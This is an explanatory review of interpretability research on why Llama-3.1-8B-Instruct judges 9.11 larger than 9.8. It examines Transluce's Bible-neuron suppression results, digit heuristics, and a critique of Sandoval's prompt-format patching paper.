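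In these experiments, probes that estimated each number separately did no better than chance when the two differed by less than about 15%, and 9.8 is only 7.6% larger than 9.11. The model's estimates of size may therefore be too rough to separate this pair, in which case the result would depend on rules about digits. However, probes that read the comparison directly did better on close numbers, so the model may have more precise information than the separate estimates suggest.

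### How models seem to compare numbers

Hindupur and colleagues describe the comparison itself in the most detail. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an example, that the maximum of 12 and 4 is 12, and asked for the maximum of two other numbers. By patching activity between runs, they found the following sequence:

1. The activity at each number's last token represents its size along a single direction.
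2. An attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. The model adds the two together, giving *v*₁*f*₁(*y*₁) + *v*₂*f*₂(*y*₂). Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the numbers, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are directions, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ convert each number into an amount along its direction.
3. Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges. Some respond only when the numbers fall in a certain range.
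4. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial comparisons into a signal that shows which number is larger.

Twelve neurons, six in each of the two layers, performed much of this computation. The model also represented the position of the larger number, not its value. When the researchers copied activity from a run with 60 and 10 into a run with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, the first number.

This is the same model as in the 9.11 transcript. If its comparison process received 11 and 8, it would correctly choose 11 as larger, but the final answer would still be wrong. The whole-number explanation therefore does not require a fault in the comparison process. But Hindupur and colleagues did not test decimals, so nobody knows whether the digits after the point enter this process.

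Models can compare numbers correctly in different ways, so the 9.11 error may not have the same cause in every model. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026), Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" All six were right at least 98% of the time, and in all of them the position of the leading digit had a measurable effect on the answer. In the Qwen models, one or two attention heads produced most of the signal that one number was greater than the other. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, many components contributed to this signal, which appeared before the most influential heads.

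The emphasis on leading digits creates a problem for the whole-number explanation. A model that compared only the leading digits after the decimal point would compare 8 with 1 and choose 9.8. To choose 9.11, it must also take into account that 11 has more digits than 8. Neither study shows how models do this, because both tested only pairs of numbers with the same number of digits. Hindupur and colleagues also used only pairs with different first digits, so the tens digit was enough to decide every two-digit comparison.

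The best evidence for rough rules comes from measurements with units. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues asked models to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The exact method is to convert both to the same unit. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between them is

log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ −0.04

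where 0.01 and 1 are the lengths of a centimetre and a metre in metres. The negative result means that 1.2 m is longer, and its small size means that the two are close. A model could also use two rough cues: 110 is larger than 1.2, but a metre is longer than a centimetre. In this example, the cues point to different answers.

The models usually succeeded when the quantities were far apart and made more mistakes when the quantities were close. The researchers tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer to the other for metric lengths. The exact difference between the lengths explained 69% of the variation overall, but only 2% when the lengths were close. Two yes-or-no cues, about which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 82% overall and 76% in the close cases.

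Sasaki and colleagues also altered the activity that represented the differences between the numbers and between the units. The models' answers changed as predicted, and more reliably than when the researchers altered the activity that represented the converted quantities. The results were similar in Qwen3, which mostly splits numbers into single digits, and Olmo 3, which mostly groups digits in threes. This is further evidence that the use of rough cues does not depend on one kind of tokeniser.

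The 9.11 error could arise in a similar way. The first digit after the point suggests that 9.8 is larger, but 9.11 has an extra digit, and 11 is larger than 8 if the digits after the point are read as whole numbers. If the model weighs these cues against one another, the result could be close, and small changes could alter it. Sasaki and colleagues show that models combine rough cues when they compare measurements, but every number in their experiment had exactly three digits after the point, so they did not test this conflict.

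### What the view leaves unexplained

A chatbot that applied a fixed rule about whole numbers should give the same answer every time, but some chatbots in 2024 gave varying answers. A balance of several cues explains this variation better than a single rule does, but it doesn't explain why one cue is stronger than another. Associations with dates or verses could be part of the reason.

The view also does not explain where the rule comes from. The model may have learned it partly from dates, software versions and verse numbers, where 11 comes after 8. If so, texts such as the Bible could have helped cause the error during training, even if the model no longer uses the concept of a verse when it compares 9.8 with 9.11.

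Transluce reported that accuracy rose when it suppressed the Bible neurons, and this result is the hardest to reconcile with this view. If the model only compares 11 with 8, these neurons should make no difference. One possible answer is that the neurons' descriptions are incomplete and they help with comparisons in general.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives an example of how this could happen. The researchers studied how GPT-2 completes the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. They used a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder to find features that influenced the answer. The feature that most strongly favoured "18" was most active on later years in passages full of dates. Someone who saw only these passages would probably call it a date feature, but it also favoured large numbers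 in the answer, especially those above 60. Another feature was active just before the largest number in a series, whether the series was of years, prices or measurements.

If some of Llama's Bible neurons similarly help with comparisons in general, suppressing them could weaken the preference for 11 even if the model never treats 9.11 as a verse. This is only a possibility, because Goodfire chose its features using a single sentence in a much smaller and older model. The preference for 11 may also have been so slight that suppressing many other groups of neurons would have had the same effect. If the Bible neurons do help with comparisons in general, suppressing them should also affect comparisons of whole numbers, such as 8 and 11.

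## The view that the prompt's format decides the answer

Whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compares 9.8 and 9.11 correctly may depend on a few characters around the question. Sandoval, a professor at New York University, reported this in August 2025 after studying the same model as Transluce. If he is right, the error could come from how the model handles a prompt's format rather than from what it has learned about decimals or Bible verses. But his paper contradicts itself on several important points, and some of its experiments do not support his conclusions.

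### One question in three formats

Sandoval asked "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" 1,000 times in each of three formats. He set the temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks tokens, to 0, so it always picked the token with the highest logit.

| Format | What surrounds the question | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Answer:" after the question, on the same line | 0% |
| Question and answer | "Q:" before the question and "A:" on the next line | 100% |
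| Chat | Llama's own markers for the user's and the assistant's turns | 95% |

Sandoval first suspected that the labels and markers were taking up capacity the model needed for the numbers. In layer 10, they accounted for 75.6% of the attention heads' output in the failing formats and 59.4% in the working one. But varying their share between 40% and 60% didn't change the answer, so he gave up this idea.

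Other work makes it plausible that format has some effect. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 maths questions each, with and without their chat templates, using the same worked example both times. The template lowered the accuracy of all six, usually substantially. Sasaki and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base tended to do better when the question "Which is larger" came before the two quantities than when it came after them. With either order, though, the model had the most trouble with quantities that were close together. Format can therefore change how often a model makes mistakes without changing which comparisons are hard for it.

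Neither study found anything like a switch from 0% to 100%. A "Q:" and "A:" layout also doesn't always prevent a model from comparing numbers correctly. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* used this layout with models that included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it reported perfect scores on numbers written in the same notation.

### Reading the prediction at each layer

Sandoval used the logit lens to find where the formats diverge. This method applies the model's final step to the activity at an earlier layer, which gives the token the model would predict if it stopped there.

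The predictions in the two formats looked similar until layer 25. At that layer, "9" became the top prediction in the plain format, with a probability of 22.2%, although the probability is 58.5% in one of the paper's figures. In the question-and-answer format, the top prediction was "both", with 36.5%, and "9" had only 0.3%. Sandoval concluded that the error becomes irreversible at this layer.

However, both possible answers begin with "9", so the probability of "9" does not show which number the model will give. The later probabilities of "8" and "11" would show this, but Sandoval does not report them. The difference at layer 25 may be only a difference in how the model begins its reply.

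### Patching whole layers

Sandoval then tried to repair the error by patching. He first copied the full activity of layers between 20 and 30 from the plain run into the failing run, but the model produced gibberish, such as repeated slashes and the letters "php". He inferred that the two formats put the model into incompatible internal states, so activity from one is meaningless in the other.

That inference is doubtful. If a patch replaces all of a layer's activity, at every token, with activity from the plain run, the remaining layers receive exactly what they received in that run and should give the same answer. An incompatibility between formats should not matter, because none of the failing run's activity reaches those layers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls patching at all positions uninformative for this reason, and its researchers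 patched this kind of activity only at the last token before the model's choice.

The gibberish more likely arose because the prompts have different numbers of tokens. Sandoval copied activity by position, up to the length of the shorter prompt. But the "Q:" at the start of one prompt shifts all the later words, so one word's activity was copied to another word's position. Any tokens beyond the shorter prompt's length kept their own activity.

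Other studies are designed to avoid this. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models interpret drug names, used only prompts that matched in token count, both in the drug name and in the full text. *Temporal Preference Concepts* used prompts of unequal length, so it matched each section of one prompt with the corresponding section of the other. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends swapping key words for similar ones of equal length, because unnatural input can disrupt a model's normal processing and give misleading results.

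### Patching attention at layer 10

Sandoval corrected the error with a narrower patch, which copied only the output of the attention heads and let the MLP process it in its new setting. The patch worked only at layer 10, where the model answered correctly in all 1,000 runs. At layers 6 to 9, the model kept making the error or gave an ambiguous answer, and at layers 11 to 28 it made the error again.

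He also reversed the patch, and activity from the failing format made the plain prompt fail, again in every run. This is the best evidence in the paper that something at layer 10 affects the answer. A patch that merely disrupted the computation might correct an error by luck, but it would be less likely to both correct one prompt and make the other fail.

The result is limited because the mismatch between positions also affects these patches, and because Sandoval does not report testing whether copying layer 10's attention from an unrelated prompt also changes the answer.

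It is also unclear what he copied. Some passages describe the heads' output, while others describe their attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each token takes from each earlier token. Copying the output brings in information from the other run, possibly including which number is larger, whereas copying the pattern changes only how much the heads take from each token in the current prompt. If copying the pattern alone reversed the answer, that would be much better evidence that the format misdirects attention.

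Sandoval reports that replacing less than 60% of the pattern had no effect, while replacing 60% or more always repaired the error. He takes this as a sign that the model has separate modes of computation, with nothing in between. But at temperature 0, a single prompt gives either a right or a wrong answer, so the answer would flip suddenly when the logit of "8" or "11" overtook the other, even if both changed gradually. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between the two logits, which would show whether the change was gradual.

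The 60% figure in Sandoval's paper is the share of the attention pattern that he had to replace. *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a later notice from his own school, NYU Tandon, instead describes it as an improvement in accuracy.

### The claim about even-numbered heads

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31. Sandoval reports that patching any eight of the even-numbered heads always repaired the error, that patching seven or fewer never did, and that patching odd-numbered heads had no effect in any combination. He concludes that the even-numbered heads compare numbers and the odd-numbered heads do something else.

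This would be a remarkable discovery, because nothing in the model's design distinguishes even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones. Swapping heads 0 and 1, together with their connections, would not change the model's output.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many heads the repair needs. Its introduction states that all 32 are necessary and that any smaller set fails completely. One figure shows each even-numbered head repairing the error on its own, but a table lists a 0% success rate for single heads. Head 27, which is odd-numbered, had the largest difference in attention between the formats.

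The scale of the experiment is hard to believe too. Sandoval says he tested every combination of 1 to 16 heads in each group, 50 times each. Sixteen heads have 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 such combinations, so the two groups would require about 6.6 million runs. He reports a total computing time of four to five hours on one graphics processor, handling one prompt at a time. Finishing the runs in that time would require more than 360 answers per second.

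Sandoval explains the threshold with features from a sparse autoencoder. He argues that a correct comparison needs five particular features and that each even-numbered attention head contributes to two or three of them. Eight of these heads always activate all five features, while seven are certain to activate only four.

This does not work even as arithmetic if a single head is enough to activate a feature. If eight heads together activate all five features, at most five of them are needed, one for each feature. Some groups of seven heads should therefore succeed, but Sandoval reports that none did.

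### Features for format and features for numbers

Sandoval also uses the features to help explain the error. He compared the 20 most prominent features in the working and failing formats at several layers.

| Layer | Features in both top 20s |
|---|---|
| 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 16 |
| 13 | 8 |
| 14 | 12 |
| 25 | 12 |
| 31 | 16 |

In his account, the model separates the formats by layer 7 and brings them back together at layer 10, where features that detect the format overpower those that handle numbers. Feature 25523, which he says detects the question-and-answer format, was 1.53 times as active in the failing format, and feature 22441, for question prefixes, was 1.64 times as active.

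An appendix reports almost the same ratios for features 25523 and 22441 at layer 13 and describes them as features for processing numbers. Researchers normally train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so features with the same index at different layers are unrelated. At least one of these passages must be wrong. If the features process numbers, their extra activity is no evidence that the model was responding to the format.

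Sandoval acknowledges that he interpreted the features based on when they were active and did not test their effects. An obvious test would be to suppress feature 25523 in the failing format. If the feature causes the error, the answer should improve.

### The eight "hijacker" neurons

Sandoval did run a suppression test on neurons. It is of particular interest because Transluce had reported success with a similar method on the same model. He looked for neurons that the chat format made unusually active, and gave each neuron in layers 7 to 15 a score:

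score = activation in the failing format − activation in the working format

He measured both activations at the last token of the prompt. He called the eight neurons with the highest scores the hijacker circuit.

He then fixed all eight at the same value, lowering it from 0 to −5 in steps of 0.25. At each value he generated 20 answers and counted how many contained the error and how many were incoherent. He wanted a value that removed the error without damaging the model's ability to answer, but concluded that suppressing components like these could not achieve this.

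The range of values is a problem because −5 is far outside the activations the neurons showed here. A table of ten neurons, including several he names as part of the circuit, gives activations between 0.01 and 1.80, most below 0.2. Zero is an ordinary value for such neurons, but incoherent answers at −5 would be unsurprising whichever neurons he had chosen.

Sandoval therefore needed to compare his eight neurons with others. He describes repeating the whole sweep on eight random neurons from the same layers, but gives no results for them. He does report that his eight neurons were almost inactive when he asked the model who Nicholas Carlini is. This suggests that they do not respond to everything, but one unrelated question is a weak test.

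He also tried steering. For each neuron, he subtracted its activation in the failing run from its activation in the correct run, multiplied the difference by a number α between 0 and 10, and added the result during the failing run:

new activation = failing activation + α × (correct activation − failing activation)

Setting α = 1 gives each neuron the activation it had when the model answered correctly, but no value of α fixed the error. Sandoval reports that only one neuron had a meaningful difference (0.064), yet he dismisses another neuron's difference of 0.113 as too small.

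### Do right and wrong answers use the same components?

Sandoval calls the failed steering strong evidence of "irremediable entanglement", meaning that the neurons behind the error are also necessary for comparing decimals correctly, so removing one function would damage the other. He also cites overlapping features and an automated search for the model's important connections, which found the same main ones for right and wrong answers. On this view, the format changes how strongly the model uses its shared components, not which ones it uses.

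The steering result only weakly supports that idea, though the idea is reasonable and would explain why a small change in layout could reverse an answer. Sandoval chose eight neurons out of about 129,000 in those layers because their activations differed between formats, though only slightly, and did not estimate whether they affected the answer. These neurons may have little to do with the comparison, in which case steering them would fail whether or not the model's components are entangled.

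The overlap between features also needs a baseline, because the prompts share nearly all their words and would activate many of the same features anyway. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two differently worded prompts that both produce the correct answer. If that overlap were about the same, the original overlap would not be evidence of anything specific to the error.

For the same reasons, Sandoval's experiment does not contradict Transluce's. Transluce picked its neurons partly by their estimated effect on the answer, while Sandoval's eight attention heads were not chosen for any link to the Bible or dates.

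### How much the paper establishes

The large numbers of runs add much less evidence than they seem to. At temperature 0, the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, and Sandoval says he processed prompts one at a time to ensure this. A thousand repetitions then amount to one observation, but he calculated his 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% as if they were a thousand independent ones. The 95% error rate in the chat format is also puzzling, because identical runs should give either 0% or 100%. The paper's introduction and an appendix give 100% for that format.

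A table of other models has a similar problem. Sandoval says he ran each model ten times, so every error rate should be a multiple of 10%. Five of the twelve rates are not, including 85% for one version of Gemma and 25% for one version of Mistral.

Different pairs of numbers would provide better evidence than repetition, and Sandoval tried five.

| Pair | Plain format | Question-and-answer format | Did the patch repair it? |
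|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | No error to repair |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | No error to repair |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | No error to repair |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | No |

The error occurred in two of the five pairs, and the patch repaired one of them. Yet the text states that the repair works whenever the error appears, and reports success in 80% of the pairs. That figure must count the three pairs that had no error as successes.

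Sandoval suggests that the patch failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because the model splits two-digit numbers differently. But Llama 3's tokeniser has a single token for 10, just as it has for 9, so the two failing pairs should split the same way.

The most serious contradiction concerns the formats. An appendix prints the prompt that "reliably produces the correct output", and it begins with "Q:" and ends with "A:", the format that always fails elsewhere in the paper. This may be a mistake in preparing the paper. The two printed versions also differ in one detail, since the working prompt has "A:" on the same line as the question and the failing one has it on a new line. If both are accurate, a single line break could decide the answer. This is conceivable, since one user of GPT-5's fast chat version got far fewer right answers when the same words were spread over three lines.

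Anyone with a copy of the model could settle this quickly, but nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply. The only known version of Sandoval's paper is dated 26 August 2025. The paper links to its code, but its addresses for the saved activity and an online demonstration still contain the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME".

### What the other explanations would have to accommodate

The simplest claim, that this model's answer to this question can change with the prompt's format, is also the most likely to hold up. It doesn't depend on the patching, the features or the even-numbered heads, and other researchers have found that other models are sensitive to layout too. Someone still needs to replicate the result with the exact prompts, but if it is correct, every explanation of the error has to be consistent with it.

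The association account could explain the effect of format if some formats activated dates or verses more strongly than others. The dates in Llama's standard chat format are not necessary for the error, though, because the prompts that Sandoval prints omit them. The rough-rule account could explain the effect if the format changed how much weight the model gives to each cue. A fixed rule is harder to defend, because in all five pairs the smaller number has more digits after the point, and those digits also make a larger whole number. A model that always followed either cue would have failed on every pair, not just two.

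Format cannot be the whole explanation either, because the same question-and-answer layout produced the right answer for 8.7 and 8.12 and the wrong one for 9.8 and 9.11. Something about the numbers must also matter. The layout may change the answer only when the model doesn't strongly favor either number. If so, suppressing a group of neurons could fix the error in one format but not in another, and tests of any fix would have to cover several formats.

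## Whether suppressing the Bible and date neurons fixed the errors

Suppressing the Bible neurons corrected the model's answer to the original question about 9.8 and 9.11, but removed only about half of the errors in a larger set of similar questions. Transluce's results on this larger set are still the best evidence for the association account, because the lab also suppressed other groups of neurons for comparison. The main weakness of this evidence is that the right answer had the same form in every question.

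### The 1,280 queries

Each query asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare two decimals with the same whole-number part, X.Y and X.Z. X ran from 1 to 20, Y from 6 to 9 and Z from 10 to 13, so the pairs included 3.7 and 3.12 as well as 9.8 and 9.11. Transluce put every pair into two question templates and used both orders of the numbers:

20 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 1,280

X.Y is always larger than X.Z, because its first digit after the point is at least 6, while that of X.Z is always 1. Reading the digits after the point as a whole number or ranking the numbers as Bible verses always gives the wrong answer.

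Using both orders ensured that a preference for one position could not by itself produce a high score, because a model that always chose the first number it read would get exactly half the queries right.

The most famous associations are 9.11 with the September 11 attacks and 9.8 with gravity. Each number appears in only 16 of these queries, with four containing both, so these associations could directly explain only a small share of the errors. Bible verses are a better candidate because every number in the set could be a chapter and verse.

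### Choosing and suppressing the neurons

For a concept such as Bible verses, Transluce used the written descriptions to choose 500 neurons, about 0.1% of the model's total. It then set their activations to zero while the model answered.

Choosing neurons by their descriptions was a fairer test than choosing the ones that pushed the model most strongly towards the wrong answers. Suppressing those would probably have raised accuracy whatever concepts they represented. The descriptions came from other text, so they contained no information about how each neuron affected these 1,280 answers.

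Some descriptions fit their neurons poorly. Choi and colleagues scored each description on the 20 excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly and five random excerpts, so a description that mentioned only Bible verses could score well even if the neuron also responded moderately to all numbered lists. The average score was 0.61 with a model the researchers had trained to predict activations from descriptions, but it fell to 0.38 with a larger model that lacked that training.

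Transluce also left many Bible neurons active. Terms related to the Bible matched 3,990 descriptions, and each neuron has two descriptions, so at least 1,995 neurons matched. Suppressing 500 would leave at least 1,495 of them active. These neurons could have caused some of the remaining errors, so those errors do not refute the association account.

### Results

The table converts Transluce's percentages into approximate numbers of queries.

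| Neurons suppressed | Accuracy | Right answers | Change | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 704 | – | 576 |
| Random neurons | 54–57% | 691–730 | −13 to +26 | 550–589 |
| Concepts flagged by the linter | 55–76% | 704–973 | 0 to +269 | 307–576 |
| Bible verses | 76% | 973 | +269 | 307 |
| Bible verses, dates and phone versions (Transluce's chart) | 79% | 1,011 | +307 | 269 |
| Bible verses, dates and phone versions (Transluce's text) | 77% | 986 | +282 | 294 |

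Because the percentages are rounded, each count of right or wrong answers could be off by about six. The two figures for the combined group differ by more than rounding could cause, and it is unclear which is correct.

Before any suppression, the model scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A model that always compared the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers would score 0%, so this one cannot have followed that rule consistently. Sandoval also found that the error varied between pairs. Three of his five pairs are in Transluce's set, and the model got one of those right and two wrong in his question-and-answer format.

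Suppressing the Bible neurons reduced errors from 576 to 307, a fall of about 47%. In Transluce's result, the error rate fell by 21 percentage points, from 45% to 24%, which Sandoval incorrectly describes as a 21% reduction.

Also suppressing the neurons for dates and phone versions corrected only another 13 to 38 queries, depending on which figure is right. The combined result gives little evidence that the date neurons had a separate effect, though they may have had much the same effect as the Bible neurons.

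The gain of 269 is also a net figure, so suppression might, to invent an example, have corrected 320 answers and spoiled 51 that had been right. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a reason to check for uneven effects. Removing some neurons in that study raised the right answer's average lead in logits but lowered accuracy. The researchers suggested that the removal greatly helped some prompts and left others unaffected.

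With these neurons suppressed, the model still got nearly a quarter of the queries wrong, although comparing one digit was enough to answer any of them. The corrected answer on 9.8 and 9.11 therefore doesn't show that the model could now compare decimals reliably.

### What the controls establish

Transluce also suppressed three random sets of neurons, and accuracy stayed between 54% and 57%. So removing a small number of neurons does not usually improve the model's answers.

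The Bible result is also too large to be a chance effect of which questions Transluce asked. The queries are not fully independent, because each pair appears four times. But even if only the 320 pairs count as independent observations, the standard error of the difference between 55% and 76% is roughly

√[(0.55 × 0.45 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 320] ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points. The actual difference is almost six times as large.

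Chance is harder to rule out with three random sets of neurons than with more. If the Bible neurons were effectively another random set, they would still have a one-in-four chance of scoring highest of the four. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) used up to 320 random sets for comparison. The range of effects kept growing as the researchers drew more sets, because a few happened to include neurons that were especially important to the model. In the fully trained model, the neurons linked to a construct had a larger effect than every random set for only 8 of the 16 constructs.

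Those experiments measured how much removing neurons harmed a model's predictions. Accidental harm is probably more common than an accidental improvement of 21 points, so Transluce's result is unlikely to be luck. Suppressing a few hundred random sets of neurons would give a much better estimate of how unlikely.

Suppressing neurons related to climbing did not help either. American rock climbers grade routes 5.9, 5.10, 5.11 and so on, in the same order as Bible verses. If every association with this order contributed to the error, suppressing the climbing neurons should have raised accuracy at least slightly. The result shows that a concept can look relevant without affecting many answers. Because the climbing neurons share a concept, as the Bible neurons do, it also suggests that the choice of concept matters.

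However, those climbing grades all begin with 5, and X was 5 in only 64 of the 1,280 queries. Even if the climbing neurons had caused every error on those 64, suppressing them would have raised overall accuracy by only about two points, assuming the model made errors there at its usual rate. The lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence about whether climbing grades affect numbers such as 5.11. It is better evidence that not every group of related neurons would produce a gain of 21 points when suppressed.

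### Could quieting any noisy activity help?

Transluce acknowledged that the improvement might have little to do with the Bible. A question about decimals activates many neurons with no obvious connection to the task, and their combined effect could interfere with the comparison. Suppressing any sufficiently active group of them might then help, and the Bible neurons might just have been a convenient choice.

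The random sets only partly answer this objection. Each neuron adds its activation, *z*, multiplied by a fixed list of output weights, *v*, to the model's activity. If the neurons were all in one layer, suppressing 500 of them would remove

*z*₁*v*₁ + *z*₂*v*₂ + … + *z*₅₀₀*v*₅₀₀

Suppressing neurons in several layers has more complicated effects than suppressing them in one, because each change also affects later neurons. In either case, if most of the random neurons had activations near zero, suppressing them would change very little. A random set with as many neurons as the Bible set can therefore remove much less activity.

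Huang and Liu (2026) discuss this problem in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, which reports their own experiments on Qwen3 models. They first compared a chosen neuron with 100 random neurons whose output weights were similar in size, but noted that the neurons were not matched on how much activity zeroing removed. In a later experiment, they matched a control neuron by the size of the change it made to the model's activity. Across twelve prompts, changing the chosen neuron shifted the model's preference between 17 and 23 by an average of 0.636 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.060 for the control neuron. This is stronger evidence that the chosen neuron itself mattered, although it rests on only one matched control.

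The concepts flagged by the linter are a better control for Transluce's test than random neurons, because the linter works from neurons that rank highly on a prompt. At least some neurons associated with these concepts were therefore active or had high attributions. Suppressing the least helpful of these groups left accuracy at 55%. If suppressing any active group were enough to improve accuracy, suppressing that one should have helped too.

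This makes the simplest version of the noisy-activity explanation unlikely. But the Bible neurons may have been more active than the other groups, or may have had larger output weights, so suppressing them may have removed more noise. To rule this out, researchers would need to suppress groups of neurons with unrelated descriptions, chosen so that suppressing them removes about as much activity on the same queries.

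### A preference for one decimal digit would look like a repair

The right answer in all 1,280 queries has one digit after the decimal point, and the wrong answer has two. If suppression made the model choose numbers with one decimal digit more often, its score would rise even if it had become no better at comparing decimals. A model that always chose the shorter number would score 100%, but it would also wrongly choose 9.8 over 9.85.

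One of Huang and Liu's supporting experiments shows that suppression can have this kind of effect. They asked Qwen3 models for a number between 1 and 40, so any whole number in that range was correct. After they set one neuron to zero, Qwen3-4B answered 17 in 77% of replies, up from 2%, and Qwen3-8B did so in 95%, up from 15%. They measured this on rewordings of the question that they had not used to choose the neuron.

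The models still answered a set of arithmetic, copying and comparison questions correctly, so the change was mainly in which number they preferred. Suppressing random neurons raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.003. If 17 had been the only right answer, zeroing the neuron would have looked like a successful repair, and the random controls would have seemed to confirm it. Random controls can show that certain neurons affect an answer, but not that the model has become better at the task.

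In Transluce's test, a fairly modest change in preference would be enough to raise accuracy from 55% to 76%. Suppose the right answer's lead, measured in logits, follows a bell curve across queries. The average lead must then be 0.13 standard deviations above zero for 55% of answers to be right, and 0.71 for 76%. Adding 0.58 standard deviations to the lead on every query would therefore produce the whole gain, without the model needing any new information about which number was larger.

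The association account is consistent with such a shift. If the neurons encoded every pair of numbers as Bible verses, they would always push the model towards the number with the later verse, which in this test always has two decimal digits. Suppressing them would then shift the model towards the right answer on every query. But suppressing neurons that simply push the model towards numbers with two decimal digits would have the same effect.

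Transluce could replace the Bible neurons' activations with their averages over many decimal comparisons, which might help show whether the neurons constantly push the model towards two-digit endings or respond to the particular question. Arora and colleagues usually suppress neurons by averaging over a set of examples. They note that setting activations to zero is simpler but can produce activity unlike anything the model normally has. Averaging would leave any constant push in place, so if accuracy still rose to about 76%, the harmful activity would probably depend on the particular numbers or wording. If the gain disappeared, a constant push would be more likely.

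Transluce does not report how the model performed after suppression on pairs such as 9.8 and 9.85, where the number with two decimal digits is larger, or on questions about versions or verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.8. A model that always chose the number with one decimal digit would get both kinds of question wrong.

The lab also didn't report how suppression affected the model's other abilities. Suppressing Bible, date or phone-version neurons might cause errors in quoting scripture or working out dates, for example. A short list of unrelated questions might miss less obvious side effects. On a larger set of arithmetic questions, Huang and Liu found that zeroing their neuron changed the probabilities only slightly on average, but much more on some questions.

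### Overfitting and neurons with several purposes

Transluce warned that its intervention might be overfitted to the examples that led to it. The lab noticed the Bible neurons while investigating 9.8 and 9.11, then tested the effect of suppressing them on a set that included the same pair. That pair makes up four of the 1,280 queries, or 0.3%, so it could not have directly produced much of the gain.

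The greater concern is that the other pairs are so similar. In every pair, both numbers have the same whole-number part, and one has a single digit from 6 to 9 after the decimal point while the other has two digits, from 10 to 13. An intervention that works across this set has generalised to other whole numbers and nearby decimals. It may not work on longer decimals, other wordings or pairs where the larger number has more digits.

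Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, propose five checks as a minimum standard for claims that a small set of neurons is responsible for a behaviour. One is to compare the intervention with baselines, which Transluce did, and another is to test the neurons on different datasets. The other three examine whether similar neurons carry the same information, whether resampling the data changes which neurons the method selects, and whether different selection methods agree.

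These checks matter because more than one set of neurons can predict a behaviour well. Cavus and colleagues applied them to neurons that earlier researchers had linked to false statements by models. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B across three settings, 19 correlated strongly in activity with other neurons. The Bible neurons could similarly be one of several groups with the same effect, so the Bible might not be essential to the error.

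Transluce also cautioned that a neuron may serve several purposes. Choi and colleagues suggest that some Bible neurons may respond to unrelated text because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so several concepts share a neuron. Setting that neuron to zero suppresses all of them, and the improvement might come from suppressing a concept that the neuron's description does not mention.

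If unrelated concepts share neurons with decimal comparison, activity from those concepts could disturb the comparison. That would still be a kind of interference from learned associations, but the mechanism would differ from the one in the chapter-and-verse hypothesis because the model would not need to process 9.11 as a verse.

### No published replication

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 1,280-query test, either on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or on another model. Sandoval came closest by using Monitor's code on the same model, but his suppression test used eight neurons that he had chosen in a different way. Later experiments by Arora and colleagues used Transluce's neuron descriptions mainly to study state capitals, not decimals. The reader who commented on Transluce's founders' letter reported a similar repair, but for one question about counting letters.

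Repeating the original test should be fairly easy, since the model and the neuron descriptions are publicly available. Testing another model would take more work, because researchers would first need descriptions of its neurons.

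## How dependable suppression of named features has been elsewhere

The other known repair of this kind comes from a reader of Transluce's launch letter, who commented that Llama's count of the letter *r* in "berry" changed from zero to two when they suppressed currency neurons. This is an anecdote, since the reader's comment does not mention repeating the question, trying other words or suppressing unrelated neurons.

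The reader had also spent a while trying to fix letter-counting errors with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) before this attempt worked. Anyone who tries enough combinations will eventually correct a wrong answer.

Llama's new answer of "two" for "cherry" does not show that it could now count letters. Suppression may simply have made "two" a more likely reply, in which case Llama would have got "orange", which has one *r*, and "strawberry", which has three, wrong. Asking how often the letter *r* appears would have tested the rupee explanation without touching any neurons, because that wording avoids the abbreviation "Rs".

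A repair like this should last only if the label describes what the suppressed neuron or feature does and suppression removes only that. If the label is wrong, nobody can predict which other prompts the repair will help. Suppression that also removes something else may cause new errors.

### Whether the label fits

Machine-written labels became common after OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations of every neuron in GPT-2. OpenAI called the explanations imperfect. Choi and colleagues scored their descriptions in the same basic way, by using them to predict activations.

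That method takes a lot of resources, so researchers often use two less demanding tests. In detection, a language model reads the label and picks out the passages in which the feature was active. In fuzzing, the model reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activated the feature.

All these tests measure whether a label predicts when a neuron or feature is active, not how that neuron or feature affects the model's answer or whether the model learned the concept during training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether training affects the scores. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random parameters.

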